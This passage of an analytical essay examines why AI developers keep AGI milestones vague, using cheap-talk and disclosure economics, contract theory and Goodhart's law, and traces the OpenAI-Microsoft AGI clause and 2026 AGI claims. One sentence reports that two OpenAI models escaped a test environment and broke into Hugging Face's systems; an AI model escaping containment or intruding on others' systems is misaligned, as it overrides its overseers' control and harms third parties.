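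| Bias b | Most categories possible | Boundaries | Reduction in the investor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0% |

These values of b are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the bias of an AI developer. By coincidence, the first row has as many categories as OpenAI has internal levels.

The model predicts that the categories get wider toward the top, whatever the exact value of b. With b at 0.02, a developer at 0.03 can credibly distinguish itself from one at 0.05, but developers at 0.65 and 0.99 send the same message. If companies want to seem further along than they are, their statements should become less informative as they approach the goal, which is when listeners most want detail. A developer talking to a regulator may prefer to seem less advanced. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017)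 works through a version of the model with the conflict in that direction. With a bias of the same size, the boundaries would be 0.36, 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96, so the finest distinctions would be at the top.

The investor's estimates in this model are right on average, so the vagueness doesn't fool anyone. It comes from a conflict of interest, but it hurts both sides. Wolitzky shows that both sides' expected losses grow with the investor's remaining uncertainty, so both would prefer as many categories as possible. The developer would gladly commit to precise and honest reports if investors could rely on the commitment.

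This explanation assumes that the developer doesn't want to be overestimated without limit. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) shows that if every sender prefers the highest possible estimate, cheap talk about a single quantity conveys nothing. An employer, for example, learns nothing by asking job applicants whether they are good workers. A company about to sell shares may be close to this position, but one that expects to face disappointed customers or a regulator later has more reason for restraint. Cheap talk can also convey nothing when interests agree completely. If everyone treats AGI announcements as marketing, companies have no reason to put information into them, so listeners are right to treat them that way.

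Comparisons may be credible even when overall claims aren't. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller has two products and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller profits equally from either, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. By the same reasoning, a developer's statement that its model is better at programming than at biology may deserve more trust than its statement about how close the model is to AGI.

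A little misunderstanding can help the sender and listener communicate. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) let a small share of messages go wrong, and they note that vague words are one cause of such errors. A listener who receives a low report knows it may be a mistake, so she raises her estimate somewhat. The higher estimate is closer to what the sender wanted, which makes the sender willing to reveal more. With b at 0.1 and one message in 126 going wrong, three categories become possible instead of two. But the listener's expected loss falls by less than 3 percent, so this is a weak defense of vague wording.

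### Claims that can be checked

A developer often has evidence that it could publish or withhold but couldn't easily fake, such as results on a test that outsiders can rerun. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and the disclosure of such evidence, called "verifiable disclosure", as two ends of a continuum. An undefined claim of AGI is close to cheap talk, while a reproducible benchmark score is close to verifiable disclosure.

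In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under ideal conditions, people with verifiable information will reveal all of it. Suppose a test has five equally likely scores, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and investors know that the developer has run it. If no developer published, investors would assume the average score, 60, so a developer with 100 would publish. Investors would then infer that a silent developer had scored 80 or less, with an average of 50, so a developer with 80 would publish too. The average for silent developers would fall to 40, leading a developer with 60 to publish, and then to 30, leading a developer with 40 to publish. Only a developer with 20 has nothing to gain by publishing, and investors can work out its score from its silence.

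A true but vague statement does no better. If a developer says its score is "at least 60", investors should assume it is exactly 60, because a developer with a score of 80 would have said "at least 80". When a company could easily be precise and isn't, listeners should assume the least flattering interpretation of what it said.

The argument works less well for claims that an ability is absent. Sobel points out that a pianist can prove by playing that she has at least a certain level of skill, but can't prove she has no more, because she may be holding back. An AI developer has the same problem when it tells a regulator that a model can't help with a cyberattack, because a low test score doesn't rule the ability out.

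Economists have found several reasons why companies don't reveal everything. One is that disclosure can take staff time or create legal risk. Suppose publishing the test result were as bad for a developer as losing 15 points, and investors assumed a score of 30 if it said nothing. A developer with a score of 60 would still publish, since it would end up with 45. A developer with a score of 40 would end up with 25, so it would do better to say nothing.

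Another reason is that listeners may not know whether the sender has any information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but wouldn't change the earnings. If shareholders can't tell whether a forecast exists, a manager with a bad one can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has none. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the AI developer never ran the test. Developers with scores of 20 and 40 will then stay silent, because investors who hear nothing will estimate a score of about 51, which is higher than either.

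This matters for AGI because most people believe, with good reason, that nobody knows how to measure it. A developer with a disappointing internal result can therefore say nothing and lose very little, since outsiders can't distinguish it from developers that really don't know. If all developers were known to run the same test, silence would hurt them much more, because outsiders would take it as a sign of a bad result.

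Disclosure can also help competitors. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose release reduces the value of a company's future cash flows. Detailed test results might qualify, because competitors can learn from them which training methods work. The best results may also be the most useful to competitors, in which case the most successful companies could stay silent along with the least successful, and an outsider couldn't tell from silence alone which kind a company was.

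Sobel notes that full disclosure depends on everyone ranking the news the same way. A very capable model may be good news to an investor and bad news to a regulator, so a developer that would show a result to the investor might withhold it because the regulator would see it too.

### Vague terms that suit both sides

The parties to a contract often choose vague terms together, so the vagueness presumably doesn't benefit only one of them. The simplest explanation is that it can save them both money. A precise term takes longer to negotiate, but a vague one costs more to enforce if there is a dispute. Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, argue that parties can save money by leaving more for a court to decide if they end up in a lawsuit. This makes sense when the event is unlikely, as AGI once seemed to be. The saving shrinks as the event gets closer, so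 on this explanation partners should define a vague AGI clause, or remove it, once they think AGI may arrive during the contract.

Choi and Triantis (2010) argue in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* that a vague contract term can discourage bad claims because going to court is expensive. They studied clauses that let the buyer of a company withdraw if the company suffers a "material adverse change" before the sale is complete. Commentators often recommend replacing this phrase with a number, such as a specified fall in revenue or share price. A number is easy to check, but a company's shares can fall when its business is healthy. The vague phrase leaves a court to decide whether the buyer can withdraw.

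Suppose a seller would gain $100 million by forcing the buyer to complete the purchase, and a lawsuit would cost the seller $30 million. If the business is sound, the seller has an 80 percent chance of winning and an expected net gain of $50 million, so it sues. If the business has deteriorated, the chance is 20 percent. The seller would lose $10 million on average, so it lets the buyer go. If lawsuits were free, it would sue in both cases. With these odds, a lawsuit must cost between $20 million and $80 million for the seller to sue only when the business is sound. Choi and Triantis suggest that parties can adjust the stakes to meet this condition, for example by fixing the damages in advance.

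An AGI clause might not have this advantage, because the advantage depends on a court that tends to get the answer right. If experts disagree so much that the verdict is as likely to be wrong as right, the seller in the example expects to gain $20 million from suing whether or not its case is good, and the lawsuit only adds expense. A crude number, like the profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used, could then be the better choice, even though profit is a poor measure of intelligence.

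Vagueness is also useful inside organizations. Eisenberg, a scholar of communication, argued in 1984 that clarity is not always a good measure of communication in organizations. He wrote that ambiguity "promotes unified diversity" and makes change easier. An AI company may employ some people who want to cure diseases and others who joined mainly to prevent accidents. They can all work toward "AGI that benefits everyone", but a precise goal might drive some of them away. A vague goal also lets the company change its plans without announcing that it has given up the goal.

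Eisenberg also found that ambiguity helps preserve privileged positions. If a term has no definition, people tend to accept the usage of whoever has the most standing, and in AI that is often the head of a leading developer. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) report that researchers disagree about ambiguity in goals. Some see it as a resource, while others see it as a continuing problem that is hard to fix because nobody knows what needs fixing.

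### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the 2000s, for example, the British government required hospitals in England to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours. Very long waits became much rarer, but researchers found that the number of patients leaving the emergency department peaked sharply just before the four-hour mark.

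A precise definition of AGI would encourage the same behavior. If a billion-dollar payment depended on a score of 90 percent on some test, the developer could train its model on thousands of similar questions and reach 90 percent without improving it much at anything else. One honest reason for imprecision is that an evaluator who promised only to judge "general ability, all things considered" would be harder to manipulate, because the developer wouldn't know what to practice.

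But Goodhart's law does little to justify a developer keeping its definition from the public, because the people who might game the test work for the developer and would already know the definition. Secrecy protects the measurement only if an independent evaluator holds the definition and keeps it from the developer. The law is also a better reason to hide a test's questions than to hide what they test. Tax authorities, for example, publish the tax code, so taxpayers know what they owe, but not the exact rules for choosing which returns to audit.

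### Who gains from an early, late or undefined date

A developer isn't the only party with an interest in the date of AGI, and the interests don't line up neatly.

| Group | May gain from an early date | May gain from a late date | May gain from an undefined date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Fame, funding and recruits | Less regulation, and a goal that still motivates staff | Freedom to stress progress or distance as needed |
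| Investors | A higher price for shares they already own | More time to profit from deals that end at AGI | A chance to sell before anyone can test the claim |
| Commercial partners | Release from their own obligations | Longer use of rights that end at AGI | Bargaining power, since neither side can be sure of winning in court |
| Safety staff | Earlier attention and stronger safeguards | More time to prepare | Room to argue for caution before any formal line |
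| Regulators | Public support for new powers | Less pressure to act on weak evidence | Discretion over when to act |

Most groups appear in every column, so the fact that someone benefits from vagueness is poor evidence that they caused it. Some also lose from an undefined date. A new investor can't tell what the shares are worth, and safety staff can't hold their employer to a promise that has no clear trigger. (This is one reason why some developers have written separate safety thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards.)

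A founder who speaks in public also addresses several of these groups at once. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that this can make cheap talk more credible. Suppose a developer wants investors to overestimate its progress by 0.10 and regulators to underestimate it by 0.06, and cares equally about both. In private, it could credibly convey two categories to the investors and three to the regulators. In a public statement that both groups interpret the same way, it could convey five, because the two biases partly cancel, leaving an average of 0.02.

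That benefit disappears if the groups understand the statement differently. An investor may take "AGI" to mean a product that will soon be very profitable, while a regulator may take it to mean a distant scientific goal. The ambiguous word lets a company tell two audiences different things in one sentence, which is a good reason to compare its share prospectus with its statements to legislators.

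### Observations that separate strategy from innocent causes

The two main innocent explanations for vague milestones are that nobody knows where AGI begins and that the concept has no sharp boundary. Both are at least partly true, but they don't explain everything a company might do.

If a milestone is vague because nobody knows how to define it precisely, the developer's board papers and instructions to staff should be about as vague as its press releases. If a company has a precise definition and keeps giving outsiders a looser one, ignorance can't explain the difference. Trade secrecy usually can't either, because competitors would learn much less from a definition than from a set of results. A rejected draft would be weak evidence that the company has a precise definition, since a company may write down a definition that it doesn't trust. The evidence is much stronger if the company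 has used the definition, for instance to classify a model or calculate a payment.

A company can choose an arbitrary cut-off for AGI, as legislators did with the age of majority, so the vagueness of the concept doesn't explain a refusal to choose one. The company might be reluctant to publish its cut-off because a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it (Goodhart's law). In that case, it could give a sealed copy to an independent body before training its next model, when it doesn't yet know which definition would suit it.

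The timing of changes to a definition can also help distinguish an innocent developer from a strategic one. An innocent developer revises its definition when it learns something, such as that a test was too easy, and the revisions should sometimes go against its interests. A strategic developer would broaden the definition when announcing AGI would raise money, and narrow it when the announcement would end a profitable right. The direction of the change matters because ordinary contract drafting also produces new definitions when money is at stake. Scott and Triantis would lead one to expect a clause to become more precise as AGI approaches, so a clause that becomes vaguer is harder to explain by drafting costs.

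One suspicious change proves little, because models, contracts and public interest in AGI have all been changing quickly, and some changes will coincide by chance. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company is being strategic. Suppose also that a strategic company would have a 60 percent chance of changing its wording in its own favor shortly before a large payment, compared with 15 percent for an innocent one. After seeing one such change, the observer should raise the estimate to 50 percent. A second would raise it to 80 percent, if the two changes were independent and not parts of a single negotiation.

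## The Microsoft contract, the unpublished five levels and the AGI announcements of 2026

From 2019 until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Neither company has published the contract, but OpenAI's announcements, leaked documents and interviews with executives show how its wording changed and what each side stood to gain. The contract is therefore the best-documented case of money depending on a vague milestone.

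### A license that stopped at AGI

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to become a product company to earn it. That July it announced that it would instead "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. "Pre-AGI" meant that Microsoft was paying for what OpenAI made before it reached AGI, but had no claim to AGI itself. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's public wording from that announcement onward in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

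This exclusion served the mission of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, which was to make AGI benefit everyone. That would be difficult if one company held the rights to AGI. OpenAI therefore probably didn't create the clause as a bargaining tool, although it later became one.

OpenAI's website stated that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that such a system fell outside Microsoft's licenses, as Goldman (2024) noted in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. Under the Charter's definition, the directors would have had to judge whether a system outperformed people at "most economically valuable work" without an agreed test. The six-member board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 was also very different from the one he sat on by the following July. The two boards could easily have disagreed about whether the same model met the definition.

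### The $100 billion test

In 2023 the companies added a second test, "sufficient AGI", according to a June 2025 report in WIRED. The Information had described the test in December 2024, in a passage Willison quotes. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits, about $100 billion, due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

The figure came from what OpenAI owed its investors, whose returns it had capped, not from a theory of intelligence. It meant that Microsoft would keep its license until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay the investors in full. This is quite sensible as a commercial term, and it looks absurd mainly because the companies called it AGI.

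The test was also less precise than it looks. Accountants can check how much profit a company has made, but judging its "ability to generate" profit requires a forecast. Suppose a system makes $5 billion in profit a year. An optimist could say that it already has the ability to generate $100 billion, because it will make that much in total over 20 years. A skeptic could agree about everything the system can do but expect competitors to copy it within three years.

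Published accounts disagree on who could declare AGI. WIRED described two coexisting tests. Under the first, OpenAI's board could decide alone that the company had reached AGI as the Charter defined it. Microsoft would then immediately lose access to that system and to revenue from it, but keep its rights to everything earlier. Under the second, a declaration of "sufficient AGI" needed Microsoft's approval. But if OpenAI could reach AGI "only when" it passed the profit test, as The Information reported, the board had little separate power.

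*As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely on the strength of one high-performing model. That worry would make little sense if Microsoft could have refused its approval, so WIRED's account is probably closer to the truth.

### Five levels, none of them called AGI

While this contract was in force, OpenAI wrote a scale for its own progress. In July 2024 it presented five levels to employees at a company meeting, and Bloomberg published them. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* gives the descriptions from the OpenAI document:

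- Level 1, chatbots: AI with conversational language
- Level 2, reasoners: human-level problem-solving
- Level 3, agents: systems that can take actions
- Level 4, innovators: AI that can aid in invention
- Level 5, organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization

Executives put the company at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2. They described a level 2 system as one that solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate working without tools.

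OpenAI's list of five levels doesn't mention AGI, so a reader couldn't have used it to tell when Microsoft would lose its rights. Goldman asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at level 4 when an AI helped to cure cancer, at level 5, or at some level beyond the list.

The order of the levels is also doubtful, because they are closer to five kinds of product than to five amounts of one ability. AI agents that ran a chain of laundromats would be doing the work of an organization, but they wouldn't need to invent anything or reason like someone with a doctorate. They would fit the description of level 5 but not that of level 4, or even level 2.

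In a January 2025 interview with Bloomberg, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that some people would call each of the five levels AGI. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes him as hoping that the levels would give "more specific grounding" than asking whether a system is AGI. Replacing an ambiguous word with a scale is reasonable, but it only works if the new terms are clearer than the old one, and Axios warned that "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to specify as AGI.

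### The paper OpenAI didn't publish

OpenAI's researchers had written clearer definitions. WIRED saw a September 2024 draft of their paper on the five levels, dated two months after Bloomberg's report. The draft rejected a single definition of AGI because the term was too vague and forced a yes-or-no answer, and instead described a spectrum of increasingly general and capable systems.

In the draft, a level 1 system uses language fluently and does a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. A level 2 system can do more complex tasks on request, including some that would take a trained expert an hour. These definitions are easier to apply than the labels "chatbots" and "reasoners". An outsider can test a model against the level 2 definition by timing some experts and giving the model the same work, but would have to decide what reasoning is before calling the model a "reasoner".

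METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how this might have gone. OpenAI's models passed a one-hour time horizon at 50 percent success between late 2024 and August 2025. Someone who insisted on 90 percent success, or on work outside software, would have chosen a later date. Still, people could have argued about a particular number, which the labels did not allow.

WIRED's sources disagreed about why OpenAI held the paper back. Some said the company's relationship with Microsoft was an obstacle to publication. OpenAI denied that it had withheld the ideas to protect that relationship, and another source said the paper hadn't met OpenAI's technical standards.

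The contract did give OpenAI a motive for not publishing the scale. If the company had published a scale that put its models near the bottom, and its board had declared AGI a year later, Microsoft's lawyers could have asked which level the new system had reached. They could also have quoted OpenAI's own researchers as saying that AGI was too vague for a yes-or-no answer. The timing also fits, since Nolan describes the talks that led to the October 2025 agreement as nearly a year long, which means they probably began a few months after the draft.

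But the technical explanation is also plausible. A careful reviewer would have good reason to reject a scale whose steps may come in the wrong order. Bloomberg had also already published the labels and OpenAI's low rating of itself, so much of any damage to the company's bargaining position had been done by July 2024. The two explanations could both be true, since a company has less reason to fix a flawed paper if the paper is also inconvenient.

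If Microsoft had been the only obstacle, OpenAI could have gone back to the levels when the clause ended in April 2026. The launch of GPT-6 Astra that September would have been a natural time to announce, for example, that a model had reached level 4. But in the accounts of the press briefing by Axios, Fortune and The Next Web, Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" and didn't name a level. This suggests that something besides the contract was keeping the levels out of use, though OpenAI may simply have lost interest in them, since they were two years old by then.

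### An expert panel, then no clause

In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement as part of OpenAI's conversion into a more ordinary company that could issue shares. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including any models that were AGI. It would hold about 27 percent of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

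Three terms still depended on AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end when AGI arrived. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods at that point or in 2030, whichever came first.

TIME put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $40 billion in August 2026. If Microsoft's share was a fifth, each year of sharing would cost OpenAI about $8 billion. After October 2025, OpenAI therefore had a strong financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a strong reason to want a delay. The panel, which Nolan called a win for Microsoft, was a sensible response because it put a check on the party that would gain from declaring.

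The panel couldn't start the process itself, so it could stop a premature declaration but couldn't make OpenAI declare AGI if the company delayed. OpenAI's announcement didn't name the panelists, explain who would choose them or give the definition they would apply.

In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it were unchanged. The public still didn't know whether that definition was the Charter's, the $100 billion test or something else.

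The clause lasted two more months. On 27 April OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would have a non-exclusive license through 2032 and would stop sharing revenue with OpenAI. Willison and The Verge inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause had ended, and Brockman later confirmed that no contractual trigger depended on the term AGI.

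| Period | Test of AGI | Who decided | What Microsoft could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | The Charter's definition | OpenAI's board | The AGI system and revenue from it |
| Added in 2023 | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits, as reported | OpenAI, with Microsoft's approval | Nothing without its own approval |
| From October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, shared revenue and research methods |
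| From April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

This sequence fits the theory of vague contracts fairly well. As AGI came to seem closer, Microsoft and OpenAI added a numerical threshold to their contract's AGI clause, then a third party to judge whether AGI had been reached, and finally removed the clause.

The price of the April deal could reveal how likely OpenAI thought it was that the panel would verify AGI. By accepting fixed payments, OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying when that happened. Suppose it expected to owe $8 billion a year and saw an even chance of verification at the end of 2027. The clause would have saved it $24 billion if AGI was verified then, so giving it up would have cost $12 billion on average. If OpenAI thought the chance was only one in ten, the cost would have been $2.4 billion. An outsider who knew the cap on payments could start to work out which estimate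 was closer, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed it. The outsider would also have to account for the end of Microsoft's exclusivity, which was worth a good deal to OpenAI.

### What OpenAI's executives said before Astra

OpenAI's leaders had been inconsistent about AGI for some time. In late 2024 Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". Heath, in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, contrasted this with the company's earlier talk of elevating humanity. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", but later that month he told excited fans that it hadn't built AGI (Fortune, 2025). By August he was saying the term wasn't useful, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025).

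After the October agreement, Altman suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might already have passed unnoticed. Windows Central quotes him as saying of AGI that "we never defined that". But OpenAI had a contractual definition at the time, and confirmed in February that it was still in force. Altman may have meant that the field had never agreed on a definition, or that nobody regarded the contract's version as a serious account of intelligence. Either way, listeners who didn't know about the contract would have got the wrong impression.

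The claims became bolder in 2026. In the spring, Brockman said that OpenAI was "basically 70 to 80% there", as quoted in Ground News' *GPT Reasoning Models Have "Line of Sight" to AGI*. He told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate about how far text models could go was over, because "it is going to go to AGI". In July, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of his appearance on another podcast, Altman said that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold.

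On 25 July, Altman went further. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the Relentless podcast (Fortune, 2026). The singularity usually means a point at which machines improve so fast that people can no longer predict what happens next. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, argued that Altman was wrong. On 4 August, OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, took the milder position that society might already have entered an AGI era without fully recognizing it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam*).

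On 26 August TIME published Heath (2026), *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, for which the company's leaders gave long interviews. Altman said he expected that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system it would call AGI. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said the company was about 20 percent short of AGI. In an episode of the Sources podcast released six days later, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

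Altman may have given the two interviews closer together than their dates suggest. Alex Heath wrote the TIME article and also runs Sources. The same sentence, about safety mattering more than "any company's momentum", appears in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), which credits it to TIME, and in the description of Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. Altman therefore probably didn't change his mind in a week. He seems to have believed both that OpenAI would soon have something it would call AGI and that the name didn't matter much.

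Altman also said that Astra would be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", and called this "a very AGI-like thing". eWeek presents this as a remark to TIME, but according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he made it at a preview for VIP customers, which Heath attended. The audience matters more here because a remark to possible buyers is closer to a sales pitch than one to a reporter, even if the speaker believes it.

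Taken literally, the executives' percentages don't fit together. They said OpenAI was 70 to 80 percent of the way to AGI in the spring and 80 percent in late August, and on 3 September Brockman said it was all the way there. The company would have needed several months to cover at most ten points, then a little over a week to cover the last twenty. But the figures came from two people, Chen and Brockman, and neither gave a scale, a starting point or a definition. Their figures are better understood as expressions of confidence.

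### "I think we're there"

News outlets around the world reported Brockman's remarks at the Astra launch, often in stronger terms than he had used. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported, citing the Washington Post, that he told reporters the model qualified as AGI. But its quotation is more careful. "I do leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves," Brockman said of whether the model qualified, before adding, "I think we're there." TechRepublic's version of the quotation, in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026), begins with "For me personally".

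He was even more careful about which model counted as the first AGI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him as saying it would be "reasonable" to call Astra the first. He added that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment he had once expected.

A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report by The New Stack that Siegler quotes.

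The fullest record of Brockman's views is a Stratechery interview from before the launch, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. In it, he said that the world was "in some ways" in the AGI era. He said the decisive model might be the previous one, Astra or the next one, but that with one of them OpenAI was going to "cross most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting what other people will call AGI, which is considerably weaker than claiming that OpenAI has met a standard of its own.

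In the interview, Brockman also offered his nearest thing to a test, which was whether a system behaves like a "real AI" that can learn from its user and adapt to their needs. He didn't care whether the learning took place inside the model or in notes that it wrote for itself. By this standard, the forgetful office system that drafts contracts and keeps accounts might count as AGI if it had a good enough way to keep notes, though Hendrycks and colleagues would still give it a zero for memory storage.

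Press accounts added to the confusion by changing OpenAI's definition. The Charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Forlini's version required a system to do *all* such work at least as well as people, while Nolan's required it to do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a person. The Next Web used "generally smarter than humans". A robot that couldn't repair a roof would fail Forlini's version but might pass Nolan's. Readers could have thought they disagreed about Astra when they had only read different definitions.

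Within days of the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on social media, without qualification, that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such declaration of the year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents. Huang's interest in selling chips doesn't make his statement false, but he has declared AGI's arrival twice on different grounds, so he is probably not applying a fixed test.

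OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly by 2027, according to eWeek. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, asked Altman about the timing nine days after the launch. The offering gave the company a reason to sound successful but also to avoid precision. Investors can sue over misleading statements, but American courts often treat vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, as too indefinite to mislead anyone. "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" would be harder to prove false than a specific claim such as "Astra outperforms people in 60 percent of occupations."

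### How experts responded

Most of the specialists reporters asked were unconvinced, for different reasons. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, disputed the facts, telling Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. That standard is strict, but critics can test Astra against it.

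Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable enough definition to judge it by. She called this "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". Her argument counts equally against a confident denial that Astra is AGI, which would need the same definition.

Two researchers who had worked on AGI long before companies took up the term also saw something missing. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did faster what he could do himself and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach thought a truly intelligent system would be much more compact and learn far more from far less reading. Bach's criterion concerns how a system becomes capable, so Astra could not meet it just by performing better at work.

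TechRepublic raised a more practical objection, that the launch materials for Astra left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by such work, so this would have been the most relevant result to publish. GDPval may have become too easy to be informative, the results may not have been ready, or Astra may have scored poorly. An outsider can't tell which from the omission alone, but OpenAI could have removed the doubt by publishing the score.

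Siegler thought that Brockman was now using AGI as a marketing term because there was no longer anything to lose by it. He found this flippant, since OpenAI had done so much to load the term with meaning, and feared that such declarations would add to public hostility toward AI.

### Strategy and its rivals

Siegler's point about cost is the strongest part of the case that OpenAI used the term strategically. While the contract was in force, the company could have started a dispute worth billions of dollars if its president had said it had reached AGI. Brockman said so 129 days after OpenAI announced the end of the clause. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he himself brought up the fact that the contractual trigger was gone, so OpenAI's leaders had evidently been aware that using the term could be expensive.

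But the simplest strategic theory, that OpenAI declares AGI whenever doing so benefits it, doesn't fit the earlier years. A declaration would have been most valuable before April 2026, when it could have freed the company from obligations to Microsoft, but OpenAI never made one. Someone who favors a strategic explanation would answer that threatening to declare AGI was more useful than declaring it, especially while OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. That may be right, but a theory that predicts both silence and a declaration when a declaration would benefit OpenAI is very hard to refute.

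Better models are the obvious innocent explanation for the change. Astra scored far higher than its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 and several other tests, so one would expect OpenAI's executives to have become more confident. People outside the company had also been saying that AGI was here, including two whose views the expiring Microsoft contract doesn't explain: Dean Ball, a policy writer who said it of a competitor's model, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who said it in 2023.

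Suppose an observer starts with a 20 percent suspicion that what OpenAI says about AGI depends on its contracts. If the suspicion is right, the chance of an AGI claim within five months of the clause's end might be 70 percent. If it is wrong, rapid progress might still make the chance 40 percent. After the claim, the observer should raise the suspicion only to about 30 percent. The same claim in a year without a major new model would have been much stronger evidence.

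The executives' inconsistency is evidence against a coordinated plan. Within nine days they said that OpenAI would probably have AGI by December, that it was four-fifths of the way there, that the term was irrelevant, and that OpenAI had already achieved AGI. A company carefully planning its use of the term before a share offering would presumably have agreed on what to say. Altman had also complained about the term in January and August 2025, when the clause was still in force, so the clause's removal can't have caused his low opinion of it.

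The innocent explanations are least convincing for the secrecy. OpenAI and Microsoft never published the definition of AGI that they were prepared to use to decide payments. Companies routinely keep contracts confidential, and releasing the $100 billion figure would have revealed what investors were due. But the companies could have published the test without the rest of the contract, as they did with the existence of the expert panel. Although confidentiality explains why they didn't have to publish the definition, it doesn't explain why OpenAI kept speaking publicly about AGI as a scientific goal without mentioning that, for its most important partner, the word might mean a sum of money.

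OpenAI was also an unusual case because of its AGI clause, its nonprofit board and its dependence on one investor, and several of these changed at the same time as its models. Developers that never had an AGI clause would make a better comparison. If their executives also began to say in the summer of 2026 that AGI had arrived, better models would be the more likely cause, whereas if only OpenAI's did, the contract probably played a larger part.

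## Capability thresholds that oblige a developer to act

On 1 September 2026, two days before Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, OpenAI rated Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks as "Critical", the higher of its two danger levels. That rating obliged the company to have stronger safeguards in place during development as well as before release, whereas calling Astra AGI committed it to nothing.

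OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a document in which they set safety thresholds and promise safeguards for models that cross them. The promises are voluntary, and each company judges whether its own models have crossed a threshold. But keeping the promises can take time and computing power and reduce sales.

### What the three documents define

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical level for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated research but none for cyberattacks.

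| Threshold | Operative words | What a test can show | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
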